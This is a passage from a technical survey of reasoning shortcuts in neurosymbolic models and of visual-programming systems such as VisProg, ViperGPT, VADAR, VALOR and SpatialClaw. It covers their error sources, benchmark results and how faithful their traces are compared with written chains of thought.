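| MNIST-EvenOdd | 10 | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Kand-Logic (simplified) | 8 | at least 10,000 | 3,455 | 8 |
| BDD-OIA | 21 | at least 10,000 | at least 10,000 | 21 |
| SDD-OIA | 21 | at least 10,000 | at least 10,000 | no repair found |

For the digit tasks, the search found one or two concepts worth labelling. For Kand-Logic and BDD-OIA, the repair had to fix every concept, so it saved no work. Takemura and colleagues used at most eight made-up examples for these tasks and SDD-OIA, and real training data could rule out many of the shortcuts.

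The counting tool in rsbench assumes that the network processes each object separately, so a low count would be falsely reassuring for a network that reads the whole scene at once.

After training, the most informative check is a test set with concept labels, which must include cases that a shortcut would get wrong. If every pedestrian in the test set stands at a red light, a network that mistakes pedestrians for red lights will seem to recognise red lights perfectly. The set can be fairly small. If a network makes no mistakes on 100 randomly chosen scenes with a pedestrian and no red light, its true error rate on such scenes is probably below 3 percent (with 95 percent confidence).

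An auditor should check which concepts the network confuses as well as its overall score. If the network has only shuffled the names, for instance by labeling every 4 as 8 and every 8 as 4, renaming its outputs fixes the problem. Renaming cannot separate the two digits if the network labels both as 6. A measure of merged concepts would detect this second mistake but miss the first.

A developer who has no concept labels can train the system several times and compare the results. In the experiment with 0s and 1s, 11 of 20 networks swapped the digits. At that rate, there is about a 93 percent chance that five new networks would not all agree. If they disagree, the concepts are ambiguous. All the networks may learn the same shortcut, though, so agreement doesn't prove that the concepts are correct.

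Another check is to change the task so that wrong concepts produce wrong answers. In the BEARS study, DeepProbLog, the semantic loss and Logic Tensor Networks got at least 90 percent of the familiar sums in MNIST-Half right, but hardly any new sums of the same digits. This test needs examples with known answers, but no concept labels. The new task has to depend on the difference between the concepts the model may have confused, as the emergency rule for ambulances does. Testing that rule in a simulator would reveal the confusion before it could hurt anyone.

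## What changes when a language model writes the program?

Most of the failures described so far begin in training. When a system learns only from final answers, one module can end up performing another's function, and a network can learn to label pedestrians "red light". VisProg and ViperGPT avoid this by training nothing. For each question, a large language model writes a short program that calls vision models already trained for general use.

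*Visual Programming* (Gupta and Kembhavi, 2022) introduced VisProg, which gives the language model GPT-3 up to 24 example questions with handwritten programs, followed by a new question. GPT-3 then writes a program for the new question in the same style. *ViperGPT* (Surís, Menon and Vondrick, 2023) gives Codex, a language model for code, a description of the available functions, and Codex combines them in ordinary Python. Neither system needs the parsers, expert layouts or reinforcement learning used in the earlier module networks.

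### One question, its program and its trace

In one example from Surís and colleagues, a picture shows some muffins and two children, and the question is how many muffins each kid can have for it to be fair. Slightly shortened, the program is:

```
muffins = image.find("muffin")
kids    = image.find("kid")
answer  = len(muffins) // len(kids)
```

The trace, which lists the result of each step, looks like this:

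| Step | Result |
|---|---|
| find "muffin" | 8 pieces of the image |
| find "kid" | 2 pieces of the image |
| 8 // 2 | 4 |

Codex wrote the program without seeing the picture, so it had to infer from the question alone that "fair" means an equal split. The `find` function calls GLIP, a pretrained object detector, and Python does the counting and the division.

A user can check whether each of the eight pieces shows a muffin. If GLIP had missed one, the program would have returned 3, because `//` rounds down, and the user could have traced the error to the missing piece. The user can also see and change the rounding. With nine muffins, the program would still return 4, although four and a half each would be just as fair.

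The code can also reveal an assumption about the world. Surís and colleagues asked Codex for a program to find the car in the correct lane and told it which country the photograph came from. The program looked for a car in the right half of the image when the country was the United States and in the left half when it was the United Kingdom.

### What happens to the four premises?

Having a language model write the program most strengthens one of the four premises behind the claim of transparency, that intermediate values match their names. GLIP learned to find objects from other data, and its weights were never updated on questions like the one about muffins. Training on such questions therefore cannot teach it to take over the division step, the way training on DROP taught the find module to select only the longest field goal. An engineer can also test GLIP separately on pictures with known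 objects.

A pretrained detector can still be wrong. *No Labels, No Problem* (Marsili and Gkioxari, 2025) gives an example in which GroundingDINO labels baseball caps as helmets. But it is easier to notice and repair a detector that fails at its intended task than one that performs another module's task.

The operations that combine the values are also easier to understand, since Python's division does exactly what its documentation describes. But names can be misleading here too. Marsili, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) point out in *Visual Agentic AI for Spatial Reasoning with a Dynamic API* that VisProg's function for cropping the part of an image behind an object instead crops the part above it. A reader would have to look inside the function, not just at the program that calls it, to find this out.

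The premise that the image affects the answer only through the displayed values becomes easy to satisfy and may mean very little. Nothing prevents the language model from writing this program:

```
answer = image.simple_query("How many muffins can each kid have for it to be fair?")
```

The only value displayed is then the answer, and all the reasoning happens inside the vision-language model that `simple_query` calls. Marsili and colleagues looked for such calls in programs for GQA, the dataset of questions about photographs. VisProg relied on questions about the whole image in 34 percent of cases, and their own system, VADAR, did so in 24 percent. Some of these questions may have been too simple to need steps.

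More often, only one step is opaque. One ViperGPT program answers a question about what the founder of one car brand would say to the founder of another. It finds the two cars, identifies their brands, looks up the founders, and then calls GPT-3 to write the remark. A user can check every step before that call. Such a call resembles the extract-answer module that made text module networks harder to inspect, but it cannot make the other functions worse, because they are not being trained.

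*Visual Set Program Synthesizer* (2026) calls the compositional process "opaque" in module networks and "transparent and verifiable" in generated programs. This fairly describes how the steps connect, but whether the steps themselves are transparent depends on how much of the program's work is done in a single call.

### How often is the program wrong?

Gupta and Kembhavi read about 100 of VisProg's traces for each task. On GQA, wrong programs were the most common source of error and affected 16 percent of the samples. On NLVR2, where the task is to judge sentences about pairs of photographs, the biggest problem was the model that answers questions about single images. They estimate that a better model for this step could improve accuracy by up to 24 percent.

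They also used the traces to reword instructions that had failed, such as by asking for a "kitchen appliance" instead of an "item". This raised the F1 score from 63.7 to 75.7 percent on a task of finding and naming people and objects. The gain comes from the same instructions whose failures they had inspected, so it shows that traces help people fix known mistakes, but not that traces help with new ones.

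Marsili and colleagues separated the two sources of error more precisely by rerunning programs on CLEVR with perfect vision. Every call to a vision model returned the true answer from the scene's annotations, so any remaining mistake had to come from the program. Subtraction gives the following breakdown of all the questions:

| System | Correct (%) | Lost to vision errors (%) | Lost to program errors (%) |
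|---|---|---|---|
| VADAR | 53.6 | 29.4 | 17.0 |
| VisProg | 31.2 | 8.7 | 60.1 |
| ViperGPT | 26.2 | 16.4 | 57.4 |

The true share of wrong programs is probably higher, because a wrong program can still answer a yes-or-no question correctly by chance. Most of VisProg's programs would have failed even without vision errors, so its small loss to those errors does not mean that its vision models are better than VADAR's.

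VADAR writes better programs because it first builds its own functions. Language models read 15 sample questions without their answers, propose functions such as `is_behind` or `find_closest_object_3D`, and write the code for them. Another language model then writes a program that uses these functions to answer each question. On a sample of 100 CLEVR questions, the full system scored 66.7 percent, compared with 60.7 percent when a single language model wrote each program from scratch.

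A language model now writes and names the functions, so the old worry that a name may not match what its function does applies again. VADAR tests each new function by running it on placeholder inputs and rewrites it if Python raises an error. A function called `is_behind` that compares heights instead of depths would pass this test.

*Transductive Visual Programming* (2025) criticises VADAR for guessing which functions will be useful before it has solved any problems. The paper's system starts with basic tools and turns recurring patterns in its solutions into new functions. Marsili and colleagues had argued against building a library from earlier programs because it may preserve those programs' mistakes. Both approaches need a way to recognise a correct function, and a program's correct answers to a few questions are weak evidence that its functions are correct.

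### Do these programs beat end-to-end models?

The early systems were more accurate than the question-answering models they called. On a sample of GQA, VisProg scored up to 50.5 percent, while its question-answering model, ViLT, scored 47.8 percent when given the whole question. ViperGPT scored 48.1 percent on GQA, while its model, BLIP-2, scored 44.7 percent. Models trained on GQA reached 72.1 percent. On NLVR2, VisProg scored 62.4 percent without training on pairs of images, while a version of ViLT trained on that task scored 76.3 percent.

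VADAR answers questions about three-dimensional space, such as how tall a table is if a chair in the same photograph is 6 metres tall. On Omni3D-Bench, a set of 500 such questions about real scenes, it scored 40.4 percent, compared with 42.9 percent for GPT-4o answering directly. The 2.5-point gap may be due to chance, since the standard deviation between VADAR's runs was 1.8 points. On CLEVR, VADAR scored 53.6 percent, below GPT-4o's 58.4 percent and far below the near-perfect score of NS-VQA, which, unlike VADAR, had learned from fully labelled CLEVR scenes.

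Better vision models could help a great deal. VADAR's programs scored 94.4 percent when Marsili and colleagues judged them by hand on 50 Omni3D-Bench questions, assuming perfect vision. GPT-4o scored 53.7 percent on the same questions, but it had to use its own vision.

VALOR, the system that Marsili and Gkioxari developed next, tries to improve both parts without labelled answers. It trains a small language model, Qwen3-8B, to write a plan and then a program. Another language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, judges most of the result, and the reward combines six yes-or-no checks:

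```
reward = format · ( w₁·runs + w₂·logic + w₃·attributes + w₄·spatial relations + w₅·code follows plan )
```

The weights add up to one, and the reward is zero if the output has the wrong format. The reward does not depend on the answer, so a program earns nothing extra for reaching the right number by a wrong method. This removes the usual source of reasoning shortcuts but makes the reward depend on the judge's accuracy. Gemini's judgements matched human ones on 87 of 100 outputs, while those of two smaller open models matched on only 15 and 7.

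Because the system is divided into parts, each improvement could be measured separately. Training the program writer while keeping the same vision models raised accuracy on Omni3D-Bench from 37.5 to 43.9 percent. A better object detector, run with the same programs, raised accuracy on CountBenchQA, a counting test, from 67.6 to 75.9 percent.

VALOR also calls GPT-5-mini to answer small questions about single objects, such as their colour. Marsili and Gkioxari compared the whole system with GPT-5-mini answering on its own, either directly or after drawing boxes around the relevant objects:

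| Benchmark | GPT-5-mini, direct (%) | GPT-5-mini, boxes first (%) | VALOR (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omni3D-Bench | 40.9 | 35.5 | 44.0 |
| RoboSpatial | 76.3 | 76.2 | 69.5 |
| BLINK | 81.0 | 76.0 | 69.2 |
| VSR | 84.4 | 82.4 | 75.6 |
| RealWorldQA | 62.2 | 57.4 | 57.3 |
| GQA | 81.9 | 80.4 | 64.4 |
| TallyQA | 55.2 | 55.4 | 51.0 |
| CountBenchQA | 84.3 | 84.7 | 75.9 |

Unlike in 2023, the model that the program calls now does better than the program on seven of the eight benchmarks when it is given the question directly. VALOR's lead on Omni3D-Bench is about three of 100 test questions and could easily be chance. The benchmarks are older than GPT-5-mini, so some of their questions may have been in its training data, but that seems unlikely to explain gaps as large as the 17 points on GQA.

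Later systems add three-dimensional reconstructions of a scene. *DeSpatial* (2026) describes two of them: pySpatial, whose programs build a reconstruction and render it from new viewpoints, and Think3D, which explores one interactively. *pySpatial* (2026) reports a gain of 3.8 percent over VADAR on Omni3D-Bench and 17.5 percent over ViperGPT.

Cho, Hachiuma and colleagues (2026), in *SpatialClaw*, argue that the main weakness is writing the whole program in advance, because the program then cannot react to intermediate results, such as an incorrect object outline. In their system, a vision-language model writes one piece of code at a time and uses the resulting numbers and images to choose the next step. With the open-weight model Gemma 4-31B, the system averaged 59.9 percent on 20 spatial benchmarks, 11.2 points more than an earlier agent that calls tools through fixed commands.

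The benefit depends on the task and the model. On SPAR-Bench, which requires combining several views, the code raised the accuracy of the largest Qwen3.5 model from 57.2 to 66.1 percent. On Omni3D questions, however, the two largest models did better without it:

| Model | Omni3D, no tools (%) | Omni3D, with SpatialClaw (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-397B | 57.0 | 55.1 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 55.1 | 52.3 |
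| Qwen3.6-35B | 51.2 | 54.0 |

Code therefore seems most useful when a question requires measurements across several images, and less useful when a strong model can answer from a single image. Dividing a task into steps can itself reduce accuracy. In *SpatiaLab* (2026), splitting spatial questions among specialised agents helped Gemini 2.5 Flash with orientation but lowered its accuracy on open-ended questions about depth and occlusion by 24 points, because early errors spread to later steps.

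Programs are also slow. According to the supplement to *Visual Agentic AI for Spatial Reasoning with a Dynamic API*, VADAR took on average 6.5 seconds to write a program and 35.7 seconds to run it, not counting the time to build its functions.

### Language models and logic programs

A language model can write both logical rules and Python. The main difficulty is translating the question into rules. In tests by Kamali and Kordjamshidi, about a third of the logical programs did not run. Those failures are easy to notice, but a program can also run and be wrong. VADAR, which writes Python rather than logic, got 17 percent of CLEVR questions wrong because of program errors, which suggests how common these less obvious failures can be.

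Suppose someone asks for a program in which a car stops for pedestrians and red lights. A language model could translate the sentence almost word for word:

```
stop :- pedestrian, red_light.
```

In Prolog the comma means that both conditions must hold, so this car would drive through a red light whenever the road was clear. The program runs, its proofs are readable and every decision follows the rule, so only a person who knows what the rule should be can find the mistake. Someone can check the rules once if the system uses the same few for every image, but checking is much harder if a language model writes new rules for every question.

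Language models can also supply the facts. Vieira, an extension of Scallop, lets a rule call a language model or an image model as if it were an ordinary predicate. The advantage over Python is that a probabilistic program can track uncertainty. In another ViperGPT example, the program looks for a drink without alcohol by naming each drink in the picture and asking GPT-3 whether it contains alcohol. Suppose the vision model gives a bottle a 0.7 probability of being juice and 0.3 of being wine. The Python program would keep only the label "juice" and return the bottle. If the language model gives juice a 0.98 probability of being alcohol-free and wine 0.02, a logic program would compute the probability that the bottle is alcohol-free as 0.7 × 0.98 + 0.3 × 0.02, or about 0.69. That result is useful only if the models' probabilities are realistic.

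### Do pretrained models remove reasoning shortcuts?

Shortcuts are probably less likely when a pretrained model supplies the concepts. Marconato and colleagues argue that a model probably has to represent colour separately from shape to match millions of images with their captions. Pretraining would then work like two known remedies, concept labels and training on many tasks. Also, if nobody trains the model on the stop-or-go decision, that task can't lead it to merge pedestrians and red lights into one concept.

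But when a prompt asks for both the concepts and a program, a language model sometimes invents concepts that do not match the input and still gets the answer right. Marconato and colleagues cite Stein and colleagues for this finding of "symbol hallucinations". These differ in cause from ordinary reasoning shortcuts because there is no fixed set of rules for the model to exploit, so Marconato and colleagues expect that the existing theory would need extending to cover such models.

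Letting a system choose its rules adds another way to go wrong. Research on models that learn both concepts and rules from answers calls the result a joint reasoning shortcut. In one example, the task is to decide whether the sum of two digits is odd, and the training data include every combination of odd and even except an even digit followed by an odd one. Write 0 for an even digit and 1 for an odd one:

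| First digit | Second digit | Is the sum odd? | First minus second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 (not in training) | 1 | −1 |

Subtraction fits all the training data but gives a meaningless answer in the missing case. Labelling the concepts would not help, because they are already correct and the rule is wrong. Language models that write programs do not usually learn them this way, but a developer who generates many programs and keeps those with the most correct answers would face the same ambiguity.

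### How does a program differ from a written chain of thought?

Many language models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. It can look much like a program's trace, as in "there are eight muffins and two children, so each child gets four." But if an experimenter changes the eight to six in both, the program has to return 3, while a model that still has the picture as input may answer 4 anyway.

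Surís and colleagues mean this dependence when they write that their approach "guarantees faithfulness by construction". They also used it to find out which functions matter, by replacing one function at a time with a version that provides no information, such as a `find` that always returns the whole image, and measuring how much accuracy fell. On a task of locating described objects, the vision models and the Python operations were about equally important.

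In experiments by Somov and colleagues, language models often ignored edits to their own checklists unless an external program carried out the last step. Marsili and Gkioxari show similar behaviour in vision models that reason in text. One model, GRIT, marked the objects it needed to measure but relied on general knowledge about stools instead of the measurements. These are single examples, so they do not show how often this happens.

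Code can also check a chain of thought while the model still produces the answer. *Active Exploring like a Pigeon* (2026) translates statements about a scene into small tests, such as `obj1 in obj0.left(view=v4)`, which is true if object 1 is to the left of object 0 in the fourth view. These tests can reveal a false step, but they cannot show that the answer depended on the true ones.

An executed program doesn't show why the language model chose it. *Geometrically Constrained Agent for Spatial Reasoning* (2026) points out that constraining the final computation leaves a model's planning unconstrained. In one of VALOR's failures, the trace was faithful to the program, but the program compared only the depth of objects in a kitchen (how far each was from the camera), when the question was about the distance between them.

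In VisProg, ViperGPT, VADAR and VALOR, the model that writes the program never sees the image, so visual information can reach the answer only through function calls. SpatialClaw gives up part of this guarantee, because its model sees the images and decides what answer to submit. Cho and colleagues encourage the model to compare its calculations with what it sees, which should catch some faulty measurements. But it could also compute a distance of 2 metres, judge from the image that 3 looks more plausible, and submit 3. To find out how often the code determines the answer, an experimenter would have to change computed values and check whether the submitted answer changes, as with a chain of thought.
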